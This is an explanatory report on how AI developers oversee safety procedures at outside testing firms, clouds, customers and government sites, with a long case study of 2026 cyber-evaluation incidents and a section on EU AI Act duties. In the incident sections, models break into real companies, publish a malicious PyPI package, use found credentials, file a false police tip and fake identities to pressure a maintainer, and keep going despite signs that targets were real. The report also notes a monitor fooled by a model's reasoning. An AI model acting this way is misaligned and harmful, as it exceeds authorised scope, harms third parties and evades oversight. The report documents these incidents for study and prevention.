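# Oversight of safety practice at remote and partner deployment sites of AI systems

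## What a partner site is and why its safety is hard to oversee

Oversight of safety practice at partner sites means making sure that other organisations carry out the safety procedures a developer's AI system depends on. A company that trains a large AI model rarely runs every copy of it or watches every use. Outside firms test the model, cloud companies rent it out, businesses build products on it, governments install it on closed networks, and vehicle fleet operators and hospitals use AI systems around people. At each of these sites, someone other than the developer decides day by day whether to follow the procedures. Shipping lines, oil companies and drug makers have dealt with the same problem for decades, on ships, rigs and trial wards that head-office staff seldom visit.

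Suppose an online pharmacy adds a chat assistant to its website to answer questions about medicines. The company that built the underlying AI model is the *developer*. The pharmacy is the *site operator*, the organisation that runs the place or computing environment where people use or test the system and carries out the safety procedures there. Its website, its staff and the software around the assistant make up a *partner site*, which means any deployment or testing environment run by an organisation other than the developer. One of the pharmacy's *safety procedures* is that a pharmacist must read every answer about a dose before the customer sees it. *Human factors*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes procedures as "agreed safe ways of doing things", which can be checklists, diagrams and decision aids as well as step-by-step instructions.

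Procedures of this kind are used together with two other protections. Training shapes how the model behaves, and *safeguards* are the classifiers (automated filters that screen for harmful requests and answers), monitoring and access limits around it. A model keeps its training wherever it is deployed, but safeguards and procedures work only where someone puts them into practice.

### Five kinds of partner site

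A developer's control over how its model is used depends largely on whose computers the model runs on. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the site operator reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the developer can filter or refuse those requests. A developer that hands over a copy of the model usually can't do either. The table shows the usual arrangement at each kind of site, though individual contracts depart from it.

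| Kind of site | Who holds the model | Who can see its use | Who can change settings | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing firm | Usually the developer, which gives the firm access through an API | The firm sees its test environment; the developer can see the model's inputs and outputs | The firm sets up the environment, tools and network; the developer sets the safeguards | Either one |
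| Cloud that resells a model | The cloud company, in accounts it runs | The customer, and for some models the cloud company | The customer for its own use; the cloud company for the service | The customer for its own use; the cloud company for everyone |
| Customer building a product | Usually the developer or a reselling cloud | The customer; the developer too, if it hosts the model and the contract lets it look | The customer sets instructions, tools and human checks; the host sets the safeguards | The customer, or whoever hosts the model |
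| Closed government or on-premises installation | The site operator or its contractor | The site operator | The site operator | The site operator |
| Physical operation, such as a vehicle fleet or hospital | Often the vehicle, the device or the operator's own servers | Staff on the spot; the developer sees what the equipment sends back | The operator sets working conditions; the developer often controls software updates | Staff on the spot; the developer only if it has a remote link |

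Testing firms measure what a model can do, often before its release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names Apollo Research, METR and Irregular among these firms and sorts their access into levels. With black-box access, a firm can send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, it can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or train the model further on the firm's own data. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The table describes the shallower levels; a firm that received the weights could do far more with them without the developer seeing it.

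Testers also tend to work with fewer safeguards on the model than ordinary customers do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reduces its cybersecurity safeguards for outside evaluators so that they can measure the model's real abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Many of these firms build and run their own sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which the tests take place. When the safeguards are reduced, protection depends mostly on the sandbox.

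A developer can lose much of its control over a model when a cloud company resells it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer cannot access those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts.

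People may still review a customer's prompts, depending on the model and the customer's settings. AWS's *Data retention* describes a zero data retention option, under which neither AWS nor the developer stores prompts and outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 is available on those terms. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. For the newer Claude Fable models, Anthropic requires human review, so AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its own staff do the reviewing without sharing the material with Anthropic. Customers that refuse this setting cannot use the models unless they qualify for an exemption. The developer thus requires a safety procedure that the site operator performs, and without the prompts Anthropic cannot judge for itself how well the reviewers do it. The arrangement is also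 new, since AWS instead required customers to permit sharing with the developer when Claude Fable 5 launched.

A business that builds a product, like the pharmacy, usually sends its requests to a model on somebody else's servers. If the developer runs those servers, its classifiers can check each request, but the developer can see little of the context around it. Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model from the system, which combines a model with an interface, data, filters and a use, and note that one model can be part of many systems with different risks. A question about a child's dose looks the same to the developer whether or not a pharmacist will read the reply. Under zero data retention, the developer also has no stored record to search when a pattern of bad answers is discovered later.

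Control moves furthest in closed government installations. The U.S. Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, uses versions of Claude on its own systems, and a lawsuit over its attempt to exclude Anthropic as a supplier put the technical arrangement on the public record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), accepted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment and cannot view the department's prompts. A monitor on those systems records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises that work. Its usage policy, which forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal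 autonomous warfare, is therefore a promise in a contract that it has no technical means of enforcing. (The exclusion itself has fared differently under two statutes. The district court set it aside, and an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).)

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a government deployment in which the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI's own safeguards stay in operation, and OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved. This is the company's account of its own contract, but the design would give OpenAI ways to monitor use and intervene that Anthropic lacked. By contrast, some installations need no outside connection. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a system that the customer hosts, controls and manages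 on its own premises, which can suit a bank or a hospital as well as an army.

In vehicles and hospitals, safety depends partly on physical conditions. A robotaxi developer may receive a detailed log of every trip and still depend on a depot worker to clean the sensors. A program that reads scans depends on the scanner, the patients the hospital treats, and a radiologist who has time to disagree with its results. Mistakes in these settings can injure people within seconds, so someone on site usually needs the power to stop the system, whatever the developer can do remotely.

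### The principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal relies on an agent to act on its behalf but cannot fully observe what the agent does. Here the developer is the principal and the site operator is the agent. The operator knows what its staff do. It also bears the wages, delay and inconvenience that precautions involve, but when a precaution fails, much of the harm may fall on others, such as a patient, a stranger whose computer the model attacks, or the developer, whose name is on the model.

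Suppose the pharmacist's check costs $10,000 a year in staff time and cuts the yearly chance of a serious dosing accident from 2% to 1%, and that such an accident would do $2 million of harm. The check prevents $20,000 of expected harm a year, twice what it costs, so it is worth doing. But if the pharmacy would bear only a quarter of the harm, the check saves it $5,000 a year, which is less than the check costs, so the pharmacy has a narrow financial interest in skipping it.

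In general, an operator that thinks only of its own costs will carry out a procedure when

*s* × *R* + *q* × *F* ≥ *c*

where *R* is the expected harm the procedure prevents, *s* the share of that harm the operator would bear, *c* the cost of the procedure, *q* the chance that the developer discovers an omission and *F* the penalty that follows. The pharmacy is $5,000 short. If the developer has a 10% chance of discovering a skipped check, the penalty must reach $50,000 to close the gap; with a 50% chance, $10,000 is enough. If the developer can see nothing, *q* is zero and no penalty in the contract makes any difference. This is why the column on who can see the model's use matters so much for everything else a developer might try.

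Even before the contract begins, the developer may not know whether an applicant has competent staff or a secure network, and the applicants with the most to hide have the least reason to tell. Economists call this problem adverse selection. If a partner skimps on safety after the contract begins, that is moral hazard. Checks before access address adverse selection and monitoring addresses moral hazard, but a developer that handles one problem well can still be harmed by the other.

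This picture doesn't always fit sites that run AI, because it assumes that the agent, here the partner, knows what is going on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the 2026 testing incidents, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the test machines had a live internet connection. Nobody was hiding anything, though better incentives might have led someone to check.

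Site operators also lack much of what developers know about how their models fail, and a pharmacy cannot write a sensible checking rule without knowing what kinds of mistakes to expect. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit from component safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, for the safety of a model as one part of a larger product, and that frontier developers do not currently supply them.

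The textbook principal also sets the terms, but an AI developer often cannot. A large cloud company or a defence ministry may have more bargaining power than the firm whose model it uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of War told Anthropic in late 2025 to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The developer's interests also differ from the public's. It earns money from its partners and wants its tests finished on time, so it has reasons not to examine their safety practice too closely.

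### Written, followed and effective procedures

When a developer asks whether a site has a procedure, "yes" can mean three things. The procedure is *written* if, for example, the pharmacy's manual contains the rule about doses. It is *followed* if pharmacists read every answer about a dose before it goes out, and *effective* if their reading catches the wrong doses. A procedure can easily be written without being followed, or followed without being effective, as when a tired pharmacist approves four hundred correct answers in a row and then approves a wrong one.

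Older industries learned this distinction from accidents. HSE connects poor management of procedures with the Bhopal gas leak, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham Junction rail crash. It gives the main causes of such failures as relying too much on procedures to control risk, not following them, and having inadequate procedures. Only the second involves disobedience. HSE also warns that a procedure alone may be a poor defence against human error. A second defence for the pharmacy might be software that blocks any dose above a set limit, whether or not the pharmacist is paying attention.

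People often have understandable reasons for departing from written procedures. *Usable procedures*, mining safety guidance from the Government of Western Australia, points out that a procedure may be hard to find, badly organised or factually wrong, or may describe the job in theory rather than as people really do it. Staff who depart from a bad procedure may be working more safely than if they followed it. An inspector who finds a gap between the manual and the practice therefore still has to find out which of the two needs correcting.

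Each claim takes its own kind of evidence. Documents can prove that a procedure is written, and a site will have plenty of them if it has an audited safety management system, the set of procedures, roles, reports and corrections a company uses to control risk. Showing that staff follow a procedure takes logs, observation or unannounced visits. Effectiveness is the hardest to establish, because serious accidents are rare even where precautions are poor. On the invented figures above, a pharmacy that skipped the check would still have a 98% chance of getting through the year without a serious accident, against 99% for one that did it faithfully, so a developer could hardly distinguish the two from one accident-free year at one site. A developer that wants to know sooner has to test the procedure directly, for instance by slipping wrong doses into the pharmacist's queue, with a block on their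 release, and counting how many the pharmacist catches.

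## How four developers relied on one misconfigured testing site

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests at the same outside firm. Each developer had relied on that firm to keep the test machines off the internet, but the machines were online. Some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months, and the first developer to find out did so by searching its own records.

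The firm is Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It has roughly 45 employees, according to Frenkel's New York Times report, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* Investors put $80 million into it in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to the news site ComplexDiscovery. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account of the case, describes a typical job as thousands of simulated attacks or more, finished within 48 to 72 hours. At that pace, 45 people can read only a small part of the results themselves.

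### Why the models ran without their usual safeguards

The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Human security specialists train with the same kind of exercise. The tester doesn't specify a method, so a model may spend a long time trying different ones. Anthropic's affected runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

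Developers run these tests before release to find out how useful a model would be to an attacker and which safeguards it will need. Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, so that it could measure what the models were capable of, but it left their safety training in place.

Safeguards were missing in Anthropic's three main incidents. Anthropic later checked the incidents against the classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, and concluded that these classifiers would have blocked all three.

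### How the machines came to be online

The test machines could reach the public internet, although Anthropic had told Claude in written instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and, elsewhere in the same account, to a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about.

A misunderstanding and a misconfiguration need different remedies. If the two sides have different ideas of how the test should be set up, writing the set-up down together would probably expose the disagreement. But even when they agree, somebody can get a setting wrong, and only a test of the network will reveal that.

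Irregular's account is consistent with both. The company wrote that internet access became available unintentionally. It also argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access, since real attackers use the internet, and promised to document each test's set-up more clearly to avoid future misunderstandings. If Irregular connects some tests to the internet on purpose and isolates others, a mix-up is plausible. But neither company explained in its account who was supposed to close the connection, or whether the two had put that requirement in writing.

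Irregular made another mistake when it named the target of one test. Its engineers invented a company name and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known website that did. This would have been harmless if the machines had been offline, but they were connected to the internet, and a few models targeted the real site.

Irregular says the instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target, but Anthropic's prompts put no limits on where Claude could search. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in bounds.

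### What Anthropic found in its records

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a separate, isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. All six runs involved Irregular's test environment.

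In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before it stopped.

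Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30.

The first search was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026), the company had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, another outside evaluator. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

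Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is good evidence that Anthropic's count is close to complete. But in separate trials, one of Anthropic's AI monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated, and Claude might have made the same mistake in this review.

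OpenAI, Meta and Google gave no figures for the number of runs they had searched when they confirmed their own incidents.

### Who told whom, and when the public found out

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday, July 24, and notified Irregular on Monday, July 27. OpenAI reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that Irregular notified it on July 29. One of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as the model's fictional target, and found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular notified Google at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

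The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July. This matches the other accounts for OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic had found its incidents itself and informed Irregular. Most likely, Anthropic's warning on July 27 led Irregular to check its other customers' tests and alert them over the next few days. Irregular's own account supports this, since it describes containing the problem after working on it with one customer.

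Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incidents within a week of learning of them. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside service only after The Information, a technology news site, reported it, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Here too, the model had attacked a real company whose website shared the fictional target's name, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

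Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. In one test, Gemini guessed a password at a company that shared the fictional target's name. In two others, it found credentials left in public online repositories and used them to get in. Google told the Guardian that it had seen no need to disclose the break-ins publicly because the models did no damage to the companies. It also said that the model had stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew.

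That reasoning covers the three companies but leaves out what everyone else could have learned. In early August, a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected other customers, and a spokesperson declined to give details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google had known for about a week by then. Anyone trying to judge how widely the fault had spread would have counted three developers instead of four.

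Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates Irregular's own account to August 14. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until five weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July | Anthropic |
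| May | Gemini breaks into three companies | The Business Times |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations | Anthropic |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| End of July | Irregular notifies Google | The Irish Times |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents | Anthropic |
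| August 4 | OpenAI discloses its incident | OpenAI |
| Week of August 7 | Meta confirms its incident | Martin |
| August 14 | Irregular publishes its account | Blaze Media |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident | Anthropic |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents | The Business Times |

OpenAI and Meta did not say when their models' break-ins happened. Some press reports, including those by Frenkel and The Irish Times, counted the Hugging Face breach among Irregular's tests, but OpenAI has said it was a separate event.

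### Whose failure it was

Many observers blamed the supplier. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) described Irregular as a single point of failure in the testing of advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, distinguished one badly configured test environment, which is a matter of supplier management, from four companies losing control of four models, which would be evidence about the models. Meta similarly said that its contractor had wrongly allowed internet access.

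All the incidents involved the open connection, and Anthropic still believes that none of its own would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But the developers are also part of the explanation. They chose the testing firm, agreed to switch the safeguards off, and were responsible, as customers, for checking the firm's work.

Irregular's account also drew criticism for vagueness. According to Blaze Media, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that it was heavy on "marketing spin" and made several break-ins sound like a single incident. Blaze Media also noted that Irregular did not say how many tests in total had ended in a real attack. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the account is unsigned and gives few details of the fixes. The account also gives no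 dates for the tests, and no named person or deadline for any of the promised changes, so a customer would find it hard to check whether Irregular had made them.

The two companies' accounts support Woodward's complaint about the single incident. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic reported that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one involved the unlucky company name. The fault was therefore broader than Irregular's summary suggests, and correcting the name would have fixed only part of it.

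Anthropic changed its emphasis over the summer. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that is supposed to keep a model's behaviour within acceptable bounds. Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated, and in its written reasoning it mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

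The new reading is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through its original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised in the original run that its target was a real company and continued, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had behaved best of the three, stopping by itself after it concluded that its target was real. It kept going in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

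Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The supplier's mistake alone does not easily explain such a large difference between models under the same conditions. Anthropic cautioned that it is uncertain how far these percentages apply outside a simulation.

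Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, called Anthropic's assessment more candid than most but objected to its wording. They argued that describing a model as "willing" to do harm treats software as though it had intentions, which can mislead or alarm people. This objection to the wording has some force, but researchers can still count how often a model attacks when they change the evidence, whether or not it has intentions.

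Irregular argued that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models can now break into a poorly protected website. This argument is about ability, but Anthropic is concerned about models using that ability on a target that the evidence suggested was real.

Other incidents also suggest that the supplier is not to blame for everything. In October Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites during its own evaluations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, and Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found to query a government map server directly. Engadget does not connect Irregular with these cases.

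The fairest reading is that the fault was shared. The open connection made the attacks possible, and the models' behaviour determined how much harm resulted. Anthropic has acknowledged missed precautions on both sides and said it would plan its fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A developer that wants to prevent a repeat can't wait for better-behaved models, because the tests are meant to find out how a new model behaves.

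An outside investigation could settle some of the remaining questions. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. These terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI, where it produced a 91-page report on the Hugging Face breach in August. OpenAI limited that inquiry to one week of events and a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

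METR's findings on the Irregular incidents do not appear to be public as of early December 2026. Three METR researchers published a separate assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they based it only on Anthropic's own report. Irregular's promised white paper on running such tests safely doesn't appear to have come out either. Meta also promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

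### A test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a comparable incident in late July. Irregular was not involved. AISI had deliberately connected the test machines to the internet because, according to its *Incident Report*, staff wanted the models to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, with the freedom to download tools. Staff had also switched off the developers' classifiers, as they usually did for such tests.

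AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

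Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stepped outside the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Irregular put the rate of incidents in its advanced simulations below one in 10,000. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI also counted lesser breaches and its task was unusually hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as though the task had no permitted solution. Still, a developer would be unwise to treat Irregular's low figure as the general risk of leaving a capable model online.

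AISI found out much sooner than anyone did at Irregular. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. A model that avoided conspicuous tools might have continued undetected for longer.

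HSE distinguishes between procedures that people do not follow and procedures that are inadequate, and the two incidents are examples of each. Irregular was supposed to seal its machines and did not. AISI set up its machines as planned, but the plan was out of date. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own admission, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A developer that checked AISI's set-up against its written plan would have found the internet access as described, so to identify the problem it would also have had to ask whether the plan was still safe for a model like Mythos 5.

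AISI also hadn't told the models how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, its instructions listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't mention the rest of the internet. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen.

### The checks that nobody made

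Before a test began, Anthropic or Irregular could have tried to reach a public website from the test machines. This check takes minutes and would probably have exposed the fault in January. It would have needed to cover every route to the internet, because checking one machine could have missed an opening elsewhere. Anthropic described Claude as reaching the internet either from within Irregular's environment or while interacting with it. Anthropic instead told its models that they had no internet access without confirming it.

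Anthropic listed other precautions that it and Irregular had missed. Either company could have watched the logs during the tests or read more of the transcripts and network records afterwards. Anthropic could also have stated in the prompt which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Its checks of the models' behaviour before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such an exercise and set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

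Irregular could have checked its fictional company names before every run instead of only when it designed the test. Someone may register a website under an unused name at any time. The company now says it needs to repeat this check continuously.

Irregular also said the attacks were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of permitted attacks, and ordinary security software flags most of what a model is supposed to be doing. The incidents were also rare and usually came hundreds of steps into a run. But in a test that is meant to be offline, any connection to an outside address is a sign of trouble, so an alarm on outgoing traffic would not have needed to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

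OpenAI, Meta and Google could have examined at least a sample of their own models' runs at Irregular. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that any of the three found the problem before Irregular contacted them. OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees on a test's scope with outside firms, how it decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and what monitoring and stopping rules it expects.

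The developers could also have arranged to be told about faults at a testing firm they shared. Anthropic had the record of the January break-in for months before anyone read it. If someone had found it that winter and Irregular had warned its other customers as quickly as it did in July, Google could have had the connection closed before Gemini's tests in May.

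## Dividing safety duties between the developer and the site operator

The developer and the site operator can each fail to take a precaution because they assume the other is taking it, as may have happened with the internet connection at Irregular. To avoid this, they have to decide in advance who does what, and write it down. Some of the division comes from law and some from the contract. The rest belongs in technical documents, which describe the conditions the developer assumed when it judged its system safe.

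### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as an entity that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The definition quoted by VDE, a German engineering association, describes a deployer as an entity that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

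These roles don't exactly match those of developer and site operator. Suppose a software company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on another developer's general-purpose model and sells it under its own brand. The software company is the tool's provider, and an employer that uses the tool is its deployer. The model's developer is the provider of the model, but only a supplier with respect to the tool.

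A company can be a deployer without technical control of the system. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), deployer status under the Commission's November 2026 guidelines depends on who takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. A brand that merely hires an advertising agency is not a deployer, but one that chooses the agency's AI tools probably is. The guidelines interpret the Act's transparency rules, so they are only indirect evidence of how regulators will read the rest of the Act.

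Most of the duties that matter at partner sites apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. The deployer's duties in the table come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the Commission's online copy of the text.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
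|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Writes them | Takes technical and organisational measures to follow them |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it, and specifies how | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Data | Trains and tests the system on suitable data | Keeps input data relevant and representative, if it controls the data |
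| Monitoring | Collects and studies experience from systems in use | Watches the system in operation and informs the provider |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Signs of danger | Corrects, disables or withdraws the system | Suspends use and informs the provider or distributor and the authorities |

A deployer must suspend use of the system if following the provider's instructions may lead to a risk. The deployer also remains free to organise its own staff. For example, a provider can specify that a person must check the system's output, but the deployer decides how to staff the check.

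Logs are a weak point because each side has to keep only those it controls. When a cloud company resells a model, some logs may be in accounts that neither the provider nor the deployer can open, and only a contract can settle who keeps them.

A deployer also needs evidence that it does what the Act requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Many mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but cannot show that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

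### When a customer becomes the provider

A site operator can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an operator takes them on if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that starts using a general-purpose chat assistant to rank job applicants could become a provider by changing its purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system.

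Amendments adopted in July 2026 specify that the original provider must still give its successor technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This is much of what a site operator needs to write sensible procedures. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

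Putting that exclusion in its terms may not be enough for a developer that still markets the product to recruiters. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the related classification rules, an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or general positioning promote high-risk uses, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

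A developer whose model goes into another company's high-risk system must also sign a written agreement with that company, specifying the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added fines for breaking these cooperation duties.

Customers that train a model further seldom become providers of that model, though they can become providers of the system they build with it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold for becoming the model's provider of one third of the computing power that went into the original, which few customers could afford for a leading model.

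Most of this is not yet in force. The amending law postponed the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The details are also unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about responsibilities along the supply chain in mid-2026.

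Makers of industrial robots may end up with no statutory division of safety duties between themselves and site operators. The amending law removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The provisions that the Commission must carry over do not include Articles 25 and 26, which divide these duties.

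### What developers' contracts pass to customers

Until the high-risk duties apply, the contract mostly determines how the developer and the customer divide safety duties, and developers have used it to give customers much of the oversight work. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required customers with consumer-facing uses in fields such as healthcare, law and insurance to have a qualified professional review the model's advice before releasing it, and to disclose that they were using AI. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical or legal advice without "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare and employment, unless a human supervised them.

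These clauses could lead to different procedures at the online pharmacy. Anthropic's wording matches the check the pharmacy already has. Under OpenAI's wording, the pharmacy could argue that a pharmacist was appropriately involved if she wrote the assistant's rules and read a sample of its answers. Google's clause covers decisions, and an answer to a question may not count as one. A pharmacy that changed developers could therefore lose its contractual duty to make the check and not notice.

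The business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI used in the same period also left customers to judge whether the model's output suited their purpose and when a person should review it. This is partly reasonable, because customers know their own business, but they must also decide how much checking a model needs when the developer knows far more about the model's mistakes. Developers revise these documents often, so a contract should identify the version that applies and set a notice period for changes.

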